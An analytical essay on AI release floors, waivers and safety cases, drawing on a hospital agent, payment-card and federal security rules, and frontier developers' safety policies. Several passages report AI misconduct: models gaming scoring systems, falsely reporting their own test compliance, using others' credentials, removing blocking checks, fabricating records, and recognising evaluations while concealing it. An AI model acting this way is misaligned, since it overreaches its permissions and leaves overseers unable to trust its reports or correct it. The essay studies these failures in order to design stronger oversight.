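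That monitoring rule also fails closed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. If the rule instead let work continue until someone proved a breach, an ambiguous alert would not stop it. Monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, and some pauses will be unnecessary.

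If people are only "expected to pause," the decision is still left to those with a reason to keep going. Under guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, a training run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. This is closer to a hard gate, although the person on call could presumably acknowledge an alert without looking at it closely.

Failing closed is harder to sustain when nobody can supply the evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. If every later model also recognises tests, a floor that requires this assessment would block them all. To keep the requirement, a developer has to build tests that its next model can't recognise. According to Infobae, OpenAI has observed that an environment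 realistic enough for one generation of models can look artificial to the next, for example because of small inconsistencies in simulated tool responses.

### Evidence that others can check

Someone can tick a box saying "rollback tested" without running the test, so the hospital's floor should require records such as the list of test orders, the time the system recalled each one, and the version of the agent that staff tested. A reviewer can then repeat part of the test or notice that staff ran it on an older version.

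Independent checks are especially important when an AI system helps build the software it is checking. *IACDM* (Moreira, 2026) describes a development method in which the model may ask to move to the next phase, but a separate program decides whether it has met the conditions. When one version of the tool lost the ability to enforce this, the model began to report its own compliance, and the developers withdrew that version. Moreira calls this a single uncontrolled observation, but the failure is plausible because a model that writes text can easily write "all tests passed".

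Genuine records can be incomplete. Tuan and Sanyal's scheme issues a certificate that ties one version of an agent to its test results, with a verdict of approved, conditional or rejected. The certificate makes it hard to swap in a different agent afterwards, but it doesn't show that the tests covered the right things.

Outside testers help with this because they choose their own scenarios. The startup Gray Swan measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8% for the best model to 62.8% for the worst. Gray Swan says that it pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions. However, it used only 25 scenarios, and running each one many times doesn't add independent scenarios. It found a rate of 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, while peralice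 put the same model's cheating rate at about 30% on a different set of tasks. A floor such as "cheats less than 5% of the time" therefore has to specify the test.

Developers can also search for failures more intensively. OpenAI gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to do this. Infobae reports that these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. The agents imitate a determined attacker better than random trials do, but a search that finds nothing doesn't provide an estimate of the failure rate.

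### Safety cases

If trials alone can't show that a catastrophe is unlikely enough, a developer has to combine them with other evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Clymer and colleagues count six British industries that use safety cases.

Clymer and colleagues would have a developer start by describing the whole system, including the people and ordinary software around the model, and listing the outcomes it must never cause. The developer then justifies its assumptions about the setting, breaks the system into parts, and argues that neither a single part nor a combination of parts is likely to cause those outcomes. Four kinds of argument can support this:

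| Argument | Claim | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inability | The system couldn't cause the harm even without restrictions | Testers may miss a strategy or a hidden ability |
| Control | The system couldn't cause the harm given the safeguards around it | Users or the model may find a way past them |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but reliably won't | Behaviour may change outside the test |
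| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | Someone must first show that the advisers are trustworthy |

The hospital would rely mostly on control, arguing that a dangerous draft can't reach the pharmacy without a clinician's confirmation and that staff can recall it if it does. This argument holds even if the model behaves well only in tests, provided the safeguards work against a misbehaving model. It is also easier to check, because staff can test the system with deliberately harmful drafts. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments in 2024, and none got full marks on all three criteria of practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems.

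On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a version for its own work in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The documentation should cover three layers of protection: alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Alignment training includes cleaning up tasks that reward cheating and penalising models that exploit them. The developer tests containment by having partly trained models attack it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, and should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, with thresholds that block progress.

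According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also call for a dissent report, in which a colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk independently. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior reviewers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security vulnerability, the company must be ready to pause every run that depends on that case.

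OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. It cites the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of capability. A stronger model may do things that no earlier model did, so evidence about earlier models may not apply to it.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls the guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants a model's attempt to do harm to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because an attempt undermines the argument that the model is trustworthy, even if the safeguard worked.

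The September guidelines covered only training. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release to customers. Such a review isn't itself a floor, because the reviewers judge whether the argument is good enough. But a floor can require that the case exists, that someone has written a dissent and that the team has answered it.

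### Should a poorly measured requirement be a hard gate?

The argument for making a crude test a floor is that a team's bias towards launching has the most effect when the evidence is weak, so even a crude test can be worth requiring. Suppose, as in the earlier invented figures, that a safe launch gains $40 million and a dangerous one loses $350 million, and that a test blocks 95% of dangerous systems but also 78% of safe ones. If 10 systems in 100 are dangerous, launching all of them gains $100 million, while launching only those that pass gains about $617 million.

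With only 5 dangerous systems in 100, the same gate does more harm than good. Launching everything would gain $2,050 million, and the gate cuts that to about $750 million. A gate that only delays launches would cost less. A developer could also do better than either launching everything or obeying the test. If a test is only loosely connected to the danger, other evidence will often be more informative, but no one can use it under a hard gate. A gate can also distort what it measures. If a developer blocks models that say they recognise a test, it may end up selecting models that recognise the test and don't say so. OpenAI's guidelines reduce this risk by keeping the models' reasoning hidden from the automated graders used in training, though a developer that keeps adjusting a model until it passes could still end up with one that recognises the test without saying so.

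Hard gates are easier to justify when the measurement resembles real use and the team has the resources to repeat it. The hospital's limit on harmful orders qualifies because staff can draw thousands of test cases from past records and few people have a reason to trick the agent. A threshold for evaluation awareness doesn't yet qualify because the choice of transcripts can change which model looks most aware. A developer could still make it a hard requirement to run the test, publish the method and result, and apply the stronger safeguards whenever the result is unclear.

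## How many requirements should be hard, and how should the rest be waived?

The hospital's floor has five hard gates, and signers can waive the other three controls. Adding hard gates would stop more systems that are safe, while making more controls waivable would give signers more chances to grant a bad waiver. Both errors are easy to underestimate because each gate or waiver looks harmless on its own.

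### How small errors add up

Suppose each gate wrongly blocks a safe system 2% of the time, and the gates err independently. The chance that at least one of n gates blocks a safe system is

1 − 0.98^n

| Hard gates | Chance of blocking a safe system |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 40 | 55% |

A floor of 40 gates would stop more than half of all safe systems, even though each gate is right about 98% of them.

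One bad gate can matter more than the number of gates. The hospital's test for harmful orders, with 3,000 trials and no failures permitted, would block a safe agent about 78% of the time. If four other gates each blocked that agent 2% of the time, the whole floor would block it about 80% of the time. Dropping one of those four would lower the floor's rate by less than half a percentage point. Changing the harmful-orders test to 17,000 trials with up to ten failures permitted would lower the floor's rate to about 30%. The hospital should therefore improve that test before removing any gates.

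The risk from waivers accumulates. If each of ten waivers independently creates a 0.5% yearly chance of a serious incident, together they create a chance of 1 − 0.995^10, or about 4.9%. A director who accepts any risk below 1% could approve all ten, although she would have refused a single waiver that carried a 4.9% risk. If she renews them for three years, the chance of at least one incident reaches about 14%.

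Even 4.9% is too low if some of the waivers weaken the same protection. Suppose the agent drafts one potentially fatal order a year, and two independent safeguards each stop 99% of such orders. If the hospital waives one safeguard, the order has a 1% chance of reaching the patient, but if it waives both, nothing stops the order. Two signers who each reviewed only one of the requests would both have seen a risk of about 1%.

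### A rule for one control

A control should be hard when the expected loss from wrong waivers is larger than the expected cost of false blocks and delay. Over a given number of launches, that means

W × L > B × D

Here W is the number of waivers that signers would grant by mistake, and L is the average net loss from each. B is the number of launches that a hard gate would stop without good reason, and D is the average loss from stopping one, usually due to delay. W should include waivers that teams request only because they expect to get them.

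Suppose that over the hospital's next 20 launches, teams would ask to waive each of two controls three times, and the signer would approve every request. For each control, one of the three approvals would be a mistake, and blocking either of the other two launches would cost $1 million.

| Control | Loss from the wrong waiver | Cost of two false blocks | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access only to the assigned patient | $8 million | $2 million | Hard |
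| Response-time target | $0.1 million | $2 million | Waivable |

These figures are guesses, but the hospital can make them before anyone has promised a launch date. The two sides differ by a factor of 4 for the access limit and 20 for the response time, so moderate errors wouldn't change either result.

A better waiver process can change which controls should be hard, though. If a more careful signer caught half of the mistaken requests, the expected loss for the access limit would fall to $4 million, and the control should still be hard. If she caught nine in ten without refusing good requests, the loss would fall to $0.8 million, and the hospital would do better to allow waivers. An organisation that reviews waivers carelessly therefore needs more hard requirements.

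The rule can mislead a board that applies it to one addition at a time, because each new gate raises the chance of a false block by less than the one before. The fortieth gate raises it by only 0.9 percentage points, since the other 39 have already blocked many of the safe systems it would stop. The board should also compare whole lists, for example by asking which gates it would choose if it were starting again.

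### Gates that fail together

The 55% figure assumes independent errors. If all 40 gates depend on one test environment and wrongly block safe systems only when it malfunctions, their false blocks will all happen together and the floor will wrongly block 2% of safe systems.

A long list of requirements is cheaper but less useful when the requirements share a weakness, as with safeguards that rely on one log. Suppose each of five gates misses 10% of dangerous systems. If the misses are independent, one dangerous system in 100,000 will get past all five. If all five rely on one AI model to grade the test transcripts, and they miss whatever it misses, one in ten will get past them. Four of the gates then add nothing, so the hospital could keep one and spend the savings on a different kind of test.

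### When the list is too long

A floor that produces many false blocks also changes how people treat it. Suppose 10 systems in 100 are dangerous and the floor stops all of them. If it has five independent gates that each wrongly block 2% of safe systems, about 46% of all blocks are false. With 40 such gates, about 83% are false.

Staff who know that five blocks in six are false will reasonably suspect an error in the gate before a problem with the system. They can't waive the requirement, so they will argue that it doesn't apply, that the failed test was unrepresentative, or that another control already covers the risk. They will often be right, but when they are wrong, the result is a false pass, which is worse than an honest waiver. Moving weak requirements out of the floor can therefore improve safety, and frequent arguments about what the gates mean are a good sign that the floor has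 too many requirements.

### Payment cards: substitutes for almost everything

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, sets 12 principal requirements for companies that handle payment cards, with hundreds of pages of detail. Companies have formal ways to depart from most of the standard. The card brands and the banks that serve merchants decide who has to comply.

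Under PCI DSS v4.0, a company can do what a requirement states, or it can often use the "customized approach" and meet the requirement's stated objective by its own method, which is close to a finding of equivalence. A company that can't meet a requirement because of a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint may use a compensating control instead. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach*, its standards director, Lauren Holloway, explains that companies use the customized approach by choice and compensating controls when they have no choice, often because they run an old system that they can't update.

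The substitute must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, and address any extra risk. It must also go beyond what the standard requires. For example, a company that sends administrators' passwords unencrypted can't offer complex passwords as compensation, because PCI DSS already requires those and they don't stop anyone from reading a password in transit. The hospital likewise couldn't offer the clinician's confirmation as compensation for a missing control, since its floor already requires confirmation. An extra pharmacist would go beyond the floor, but would still have to meet the other conditions.

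An assessor reviews every compensating control each year. The PCI Security Standards Council (2012) does not approve them itself, because it isn't on site and can't see the rest of the company's security. If the assessor accepts the substitute, the company counts as compliant under PCI DSS, whereas the hospital would record a waiver.

The standard is much stricter about a card's security code, its PIN and the full contents of its magnetic stripe. A merchant may not store these after the bank has answered a payment request, even encrypted, and may not use the customized approach. This requirement is nearly a hard gate. The appendix on compensating controls doesn't expressly exclude it, but it is hard to think of a substitute that an assessor could accept, because the aim is to leave thieves nothing to steal. The rule itself exempts card issuers with a legitimate business need. The council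 decided on that exemption in advance, as with an exception written into a release floor, but someone still has to judge whether the need is legitimate.

A merchant that misses a quarterly security scan can't go back and perform it, and the PCI Security Standards Council's *Can a compensating control be used for requirements with a periodic or defined frequency* rules out using a compensating control instead. But the assessor may still mark the requirement "In Place" if exceptional circumstances caused the lapse and the merchant has since done the scan, fixed the cause and taken steps to prevent a repeat. Recurring failures don't count as exceptional. This is sensible, but it is effectively a waiver, since the merchant passes despite having missed a requirement. A floor that includes regular tasks needs a similar rule for late ones, because staff will otherwise invent their own.

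The council has also been slow to tighten its rules. It published version 4.0 in March 2022 but left some of the new requirements optional until 31 March 2025.

### Federal systems: authorisation with a repair plan

Under PCI DSS, a control that a company has only scheduled for later does not count as in place. In US federal agencies, by contrast, a senior official can authorise a system while some fixes are still only scheduled. Before the system goes into service, the official reads its security assessment and decides whether to accept the risk of operating it. The agency lists the weaknesses it still has to fix in a "plan of action and milestones", with the work required and the dates for finishing it.

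This is a reasonable arrangement for agencies that depend on old systems they can't switch off. It also produces a list of known weaknesses, which is better than ignoring them. But a repair date achieves little if missing it has no consequences.

The Department of Veterans Affairs says it cut the number of plans more than a year old by 93% in fiscal 2025, according to FedScoop. The percentage doesn't show how many old plans remained, or whether staff fixed the weaknesses or closed the plans some other way. The department gave the figure while disputing its inspector general's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025*, which made 19 recommendations. MeriTalk's *Audit Faults VA FISMA Compliance but Agency Disagrees* describes longstanding deficiencies that could leave critical systems open to intruders. The department replied that the audit was a snapshot and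 that much of the recommended work was under way or finished. Both accounts could be true, because the department may have closed old plans faster than it repaired old systems.

Postal Times' *Review of the Postal Regulatory Commission's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* reports that KPMG's auditors found the commission had written plans for every recommendation from the previous year's audit. But the commission had not finalised or implemented the policies and procedures for running its security program, and six earlier recommendations were still open. Doyle (2025), in *Audit finds Interior computers vulnerable to hacking*, reports that the Interior Department's inspector general found many unresolved critical vulnerabilities despite past warnings.

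These repairs were overdue, but they may or may not have had formal waivers, and three agencies are too few to show how common the problem is. The cases are still a good reason to decide, before anyone signs a waiver, what will happen when it expires.

### A waiver, step by step

A sound process for a waivable control has seven steps.

1. The team writes down which requirement the system fails and why it can't meet it in time. The request should concern a specific requirement and not a total score. In the release gate that Tuan and Sanyal propose, an agent that passes at least 80% but less than 95% of its tests may launch if an authorised person approves. The pass rate doesn't show whether the failed tests were about formatting or privacy.

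2. One named person takes responsibility for the repair. That person needs the budget and authority to finish it.

3. The owner sets up a compensating control and tests it before launch. Teams will often offer extra human review, which has limits. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, list oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene among the ways that groups of interacting agents can fail. A single agent that produces drafts quickly enough can overload a reviewer too.

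4. Someone independent of the launch team decides. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* bars assessors from judging any control that they helped to design or implement. The signer also shouldn't be responsible for the launch date, as the manager who waived the shuttle's launch constraint was. Independence can cause the opposite error, because a signer who gets no credit for a successful launch may refuse too many good requests. The record should therefore include the expected cost of refusing.

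5. The waiver expires on a fixed date, or earlier if the system changes. Tuan and Sanyal's certificate becomes invalid when anyone changes the agent's code or model, and a waiver should too, because the signer assessed the risk of a particular version. When the waiver expires, the system or the affected function stops unless someone has met the requirement or renewed the waiver.

6. The signer may renew the waiver once, after checking what the owner has done since the first signature. After that, the team has to meet the requirement, withdraw the system or ask the board to amend the rule.

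7. Every month, a reviewer examines all open waivers together. The reviewer adds up the risks and looks for waivers that weaken the same protection or rely on the same compensating control. One extra pharmacist may be a good answer to one waiver but can't be the answer to four. If many teams need the same waiver, the requirement may be badly written, or the teams may need money to meet it.

Most of these steps need little work for a minor requirement, and the paperwork should be proportionate. If a trivial waiver takes three weeks, teams will go back to arguing that the requirement doesn't apply.

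### Waiving the hospital's manual

The hospital's agent is due to go live on Monday, and this time the rollback works. The second-language manual, which nine of the ward's 60 staff need, is unfinished because the translator fell ill.

The manual can be waived only if all nine can stop the agent without it. The team therefore translates the two pages on stopping the agent and recalling its orders, and each of the nine uses those pages to do both in a test. The waiver covers only the rest of the manual.

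| Part of the waiver | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Requirement and reason | Second-language manual incomplete; translator ill |
| Owner | The training manager, who can hire another translator |
| Compensating control | The two translated pages, and a bilingual colleague on every shift |
| Signer | The medical director, who is not responsible for the launch date |
| Expiry | 30 days, or earlier if the hospital changes the agent |
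| If the manual is still missing | The nine staff stop using the agent, and colleagues handle their orders |
| Renewal | Once, for 15 days |

The consequence of missing the deadline is deliberately limited to reassigning nine people's orders. That is inconvenient enough to get the manual finished, but not so disruptive that nobody will enforce it. If the waiver's expiry switched the agent off for the whole ward, the director would be under heavy pressure to extend the waiver again.

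At the next monthly review, the reviewer notices that the same agent also has a waiver for its response-time target. The compensating control for that waiver is a colleague who writes urgent orders by hand when the agent is slow. On the night shift, this is the same bilingual colleague who is supposed to help with the manual. Each waiver was reasonable when the director signed it, but on a busy night one person can't do both jobs. The hospital has to add someone to the shift or end one of the waivers.

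### Neglect outside the floor

Once an organisation makes five controls non-waivable, its staff may start to treat the others as optional. Teams work first on whatever can stop a launch, and managers ask about the same things. The harm from this could outweigh the floor's benefit.

Suppose an organisation has 40 controls and puts five in its floor. Before the floor existed, teams left 5% of the other 35 unmet, an average of 1.75 per system. Afterwards they leave 15% unmet, or 5.25 per system. If each unmet control adds 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious incident, the risk from controls outside the floor rises from about 0.9% to 2.6%. The five floor controls would have to reduce risk by at least 1.75 points to keep total risk from rising.

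There seems to be little direct evidence on whether short floors cause this much neglect. Making all 40 controls hard would be a poor remedy anyway, because it would bring back the 55% false-block rate and the pressure to reinterpret the rules.

A better remedy is to make a limit on waivers part of the floor. The hospital could add one hard gate requiring that every unmet control has a current waiver and that no agent has more than two waivers open at once. An agent could then launch with any one or two of the three waivable controls unmet, but not all three. The gate would add very few false blocks from faulty tests, because a reviewer can check it by counting signatures and reading dates.

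A limit on total estimated risk would be more precise than a limit on the number of waivers, which counts a missing manual the same as a missing bias review. But a team close to the risk limit could slightly lower each of its own estimates to stay under it. A count is harder to manipulate, though a team could still try to combine several failures into one waiver. This is another reason for each request to cover a single requirement.

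## What do frontier AI developers require before release, and where do their rules bend?

Like the hospital's list, a frontier developer's safety policy should make clear what must be true before a release, who decides whether it is true, and what lets the company go ahead if it isn't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all set demanding requirements for their most capable models. But they leave the decision inside the company, and each has at some point made its safeguards depend partly on what its rivals do.

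### OpenAI: who decides what is "sufficient"

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets two capability thresholds in each area the company tracks. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to severe harm, such as helping an expert develop a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known.

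| Area | Specific requirements at High | Specific requirement at Critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology and chemistry | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Strong security | The same |

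(A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend.)

A general rule also applies. Before OpenAI deploys a High model, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and for a Critical model they must do so during development as well. The rule is mandatory, but its strictness depends on what counts as "sufficiently" minimizing the risk.

OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice when it released version 2 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). These requirements are mostly procedural. Staff list the ways the harm could happen, choose safeguards against each, and decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it must perform. They then write a report that includes the residual risk. OpenAI doesn't publish the required performance levels, and it calls its long list of possible safeguards illustrative.

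The ailabwatch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the safeguards sections generally don't state a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, because a team that has to write down its argument can't simply assert that a model is safe, but the post is right about the missing number. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests with cyber jailbreaks and concludes that the safeguards are sufficient, without giving a score that would have stopped the release.

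OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, first judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and suggest better ones. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the group's advice and accept any residual risk. It can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses the chair.

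If OpenAI's advisory group finds the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive disagrees, the model can still launch and the company can treat the requirement as met, even though nobody can formally waive it. This resembles the Defense Department's scheme for accepting risk more than a release floor. As checks, OpenAI undertakes to document the group's reasoning, employees can ask for a summary, and the board may reverse the decision. But the board would have to act against a chief executive who has already decided, whereas a floor would stop the launch unless somebody changed the rule.

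### The instruction to halt

The strictest wording in OpenAI's framework is "halt further development," which applies until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Since OpenAI writes that standard, it can end the halt by completing the specification. The general rule then applies, and leadership again decides whether the safeguards are sufficient.

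It is also unclear when the halt begins. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment" of test results and any other evidence to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it paused only the work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). Someone who reads the clause as requiring a halt under uncertainty would have expected all work on Astra to stop. But the text doesn't equate "cannot rule out" with "has reached", so OpenAI's narrower reading is defensible.

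When OpenAI published version 2 of its framework, it expected to update it again before any of its models became Critical. It announced that a rewrite was under way two weeks before it designated Astra as Critical on 1 September 2026. Constantin reports that outside organisations would help with the revision, and that in July OpenAI had dissolved the team responsible for the framework.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite by the end of November. In late September it was still working on a framework for its safety-case guidelines, and its November account of its safety reviews described current practice. Version 2 therefore remains the most recent public text of the framework, although it doesn't specify a Critical standard and OpenAI now has a Critical model.

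### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

Section 4.3 of the framework deals with marginal risk, the amount that one company's model adds to the danger that already exists. Suppose another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent less harm, because people could turn to the other model. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements in that area, on these conditions:

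- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support that claim.

This is better than a private waiver because OpenAI has to point to something that has already happened, and outsiders will learn of the change. The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival is weak, however. If the rival has no safeguards, almost any safeguard, however inadequate, would satisfy it. The real limit is the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI assesses that risk itself.

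Rivals can also affect the decision less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of their safeguards. The framework attaches none of section 4.3's conditions to this step, so the group could find weaker safeguards sufficient because a rival had released a similar model, and OpenAI might never announce that it had lowered a requirement. OpenAI may not intend this reading, but it could easily reword the framework to rule it out.

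### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy on "if-then" commitments. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes their general form: if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to provide them. The promise to delay would make such a commitment a release floor.

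In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build stronger models outpaced its ability to meet its own safety standards. Even this version had an exception for extreme emergencies. If, for example, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic could imagine loosening the restrictions after consulting governments.

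Version 2.0, from October 2024, widened the exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its model would add little risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could also approve interim measures if they found that these gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards.

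Anthropic made some of the 2024 changes after failing to follow its own rules exactly. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal, extended the interval to six months, and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility (Anthropic, 2026). It therefore responded to a missed deadline partly by doubling the time allowed, though the delay was trivial and rushed tests are worse than late ones.

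On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 standards, Anthropic made a smaller amendment to a footnote on security. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called the revision minor. But a team about to be held to a standard should not be able to narrow it a week beforehand, even if Anthropic was right that nobody could yet stop such people.

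Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced most of the earlier structure. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. *Time*'s *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

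Anthropic then updated the policy three times by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can pause even when the policy doesn't require it. Under version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can now request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons.

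### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) explains the rewrite and credits the old policy with several successes. The company says the prospect of missing a requirement pushed it to build better filters to block help with biological weapons, and that it introduced the Level 3 safeguards at a reasonable cost.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. One is that capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Another is that governments did not act as Anthropic had hoped, and American policy moved towards competitiveness and growth.

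The remaining reason is that a single company may be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights. RAND described its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community. Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels in its policy so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

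The company deserves credit for amending its promise openly, because outsiders can at least see what changed. Quietly reinterpreting a promise misleads everyone who relies on it.

The reasons don't all support the change equally well. Ambiguous test results don't justify giving up a floor, because a floor can count an unclear result as a failure. Anthropic did this when it applied safeguards to models that might not have needed them. It complains that ambiguous evidence doesn't persuade other companies or governments, which is a reason to expect little help from them.

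The point about impossible requirements is stronger. A commitment works best when a team can normally meet it by trying, as with the hospital's rollback, and one company may be unable to stop a determined state however hard it tries. But a promise to pause is partly meant for cases where safety turns out to be too difficult. If a bridge can't be made safe with current materials, people usually conclude that nobody should open it. Anthropic's argument holds only if other companies will go ahead anyway and the public is no safer if Anthropic refuses.

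### The critics' reply

Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, lists version 3 among the reasons to doubt Anthropic. In his view, it abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts the reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who listed costly choices the company had made. These included delaying its Mythos model, strictly filtering biological content, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these choices were costly but thinks circumstances forced some of them.

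Both lists can be accurate, because Amodei's shows that Anthropic has sometimes accepted losses for the sake of safety, while Calvin's concerns whether it has to. A company that has often behaved well is more likely to do so again, but a commitment matters most when the company's executives would prefer to break it.

Anthropic's old promise was never quite unconditional, though some critics describe it that way. The first version had an emergency exception, and from 2024 a careless rival could be enough for Anthropic to lower the requirements. Version 3.0 changed the default. Anthropic previously had to stop if it lacked the safeguards, unless it could justify an exception. It may now continue unless its leaders find both that it is ahead and that the danger is significant. Unclear evidence on either point used to favour stopping and now favours continuing.

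The change also took effect the day Anthropic announced it, so outsiders had no time to object while the old promise still applied. Anthropic issued four versions of the policy in about three months, including that rewrite. Most of the later edits seem sensible, but outsiders can hardly treat a rule as fixed if it changes that often.

Anthropic hopes that publicity will replace some of the lost pressure. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it will grade in public but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, ahead of its deadline of 1 January 2027. This is modest evidence that non-binding goals can produce work. But Anthropic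 chose the goal, was moderately confident of reaching it, and judged the result itself, so this is little evidence of what the company would do if it missed a goal that mattered for a launch.

The risk reports have stricter requirements. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, in which it must explain the gaps between its own safeguards and those it recommends to the industry. Some reports also need outside review. Reviewers can embarrass the company by disagreeing, but they can't veto a release, and the fixed schedule doesn't require a report before any particular launch.

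### Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. The model can be released generally only after the appropriate internal governance body finds the case adequate. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Like OpenAI, the company applies its release standard to itself.

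Google DeepMind's framework also has an exception that depends on what rivals do, and it is worded more broadly than OpenAI's. The February 2025 version says that some safeguards do much less good if only one company adopts them. It presents the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and says that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them too. The framework doesn't require the company to confirm that a rival has released an unprotected model, or to announce that it has lowered one of its own requirements.

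All three companies had already signed a simpler set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies agreed to at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to publish frameworks explaining how they would stay below them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

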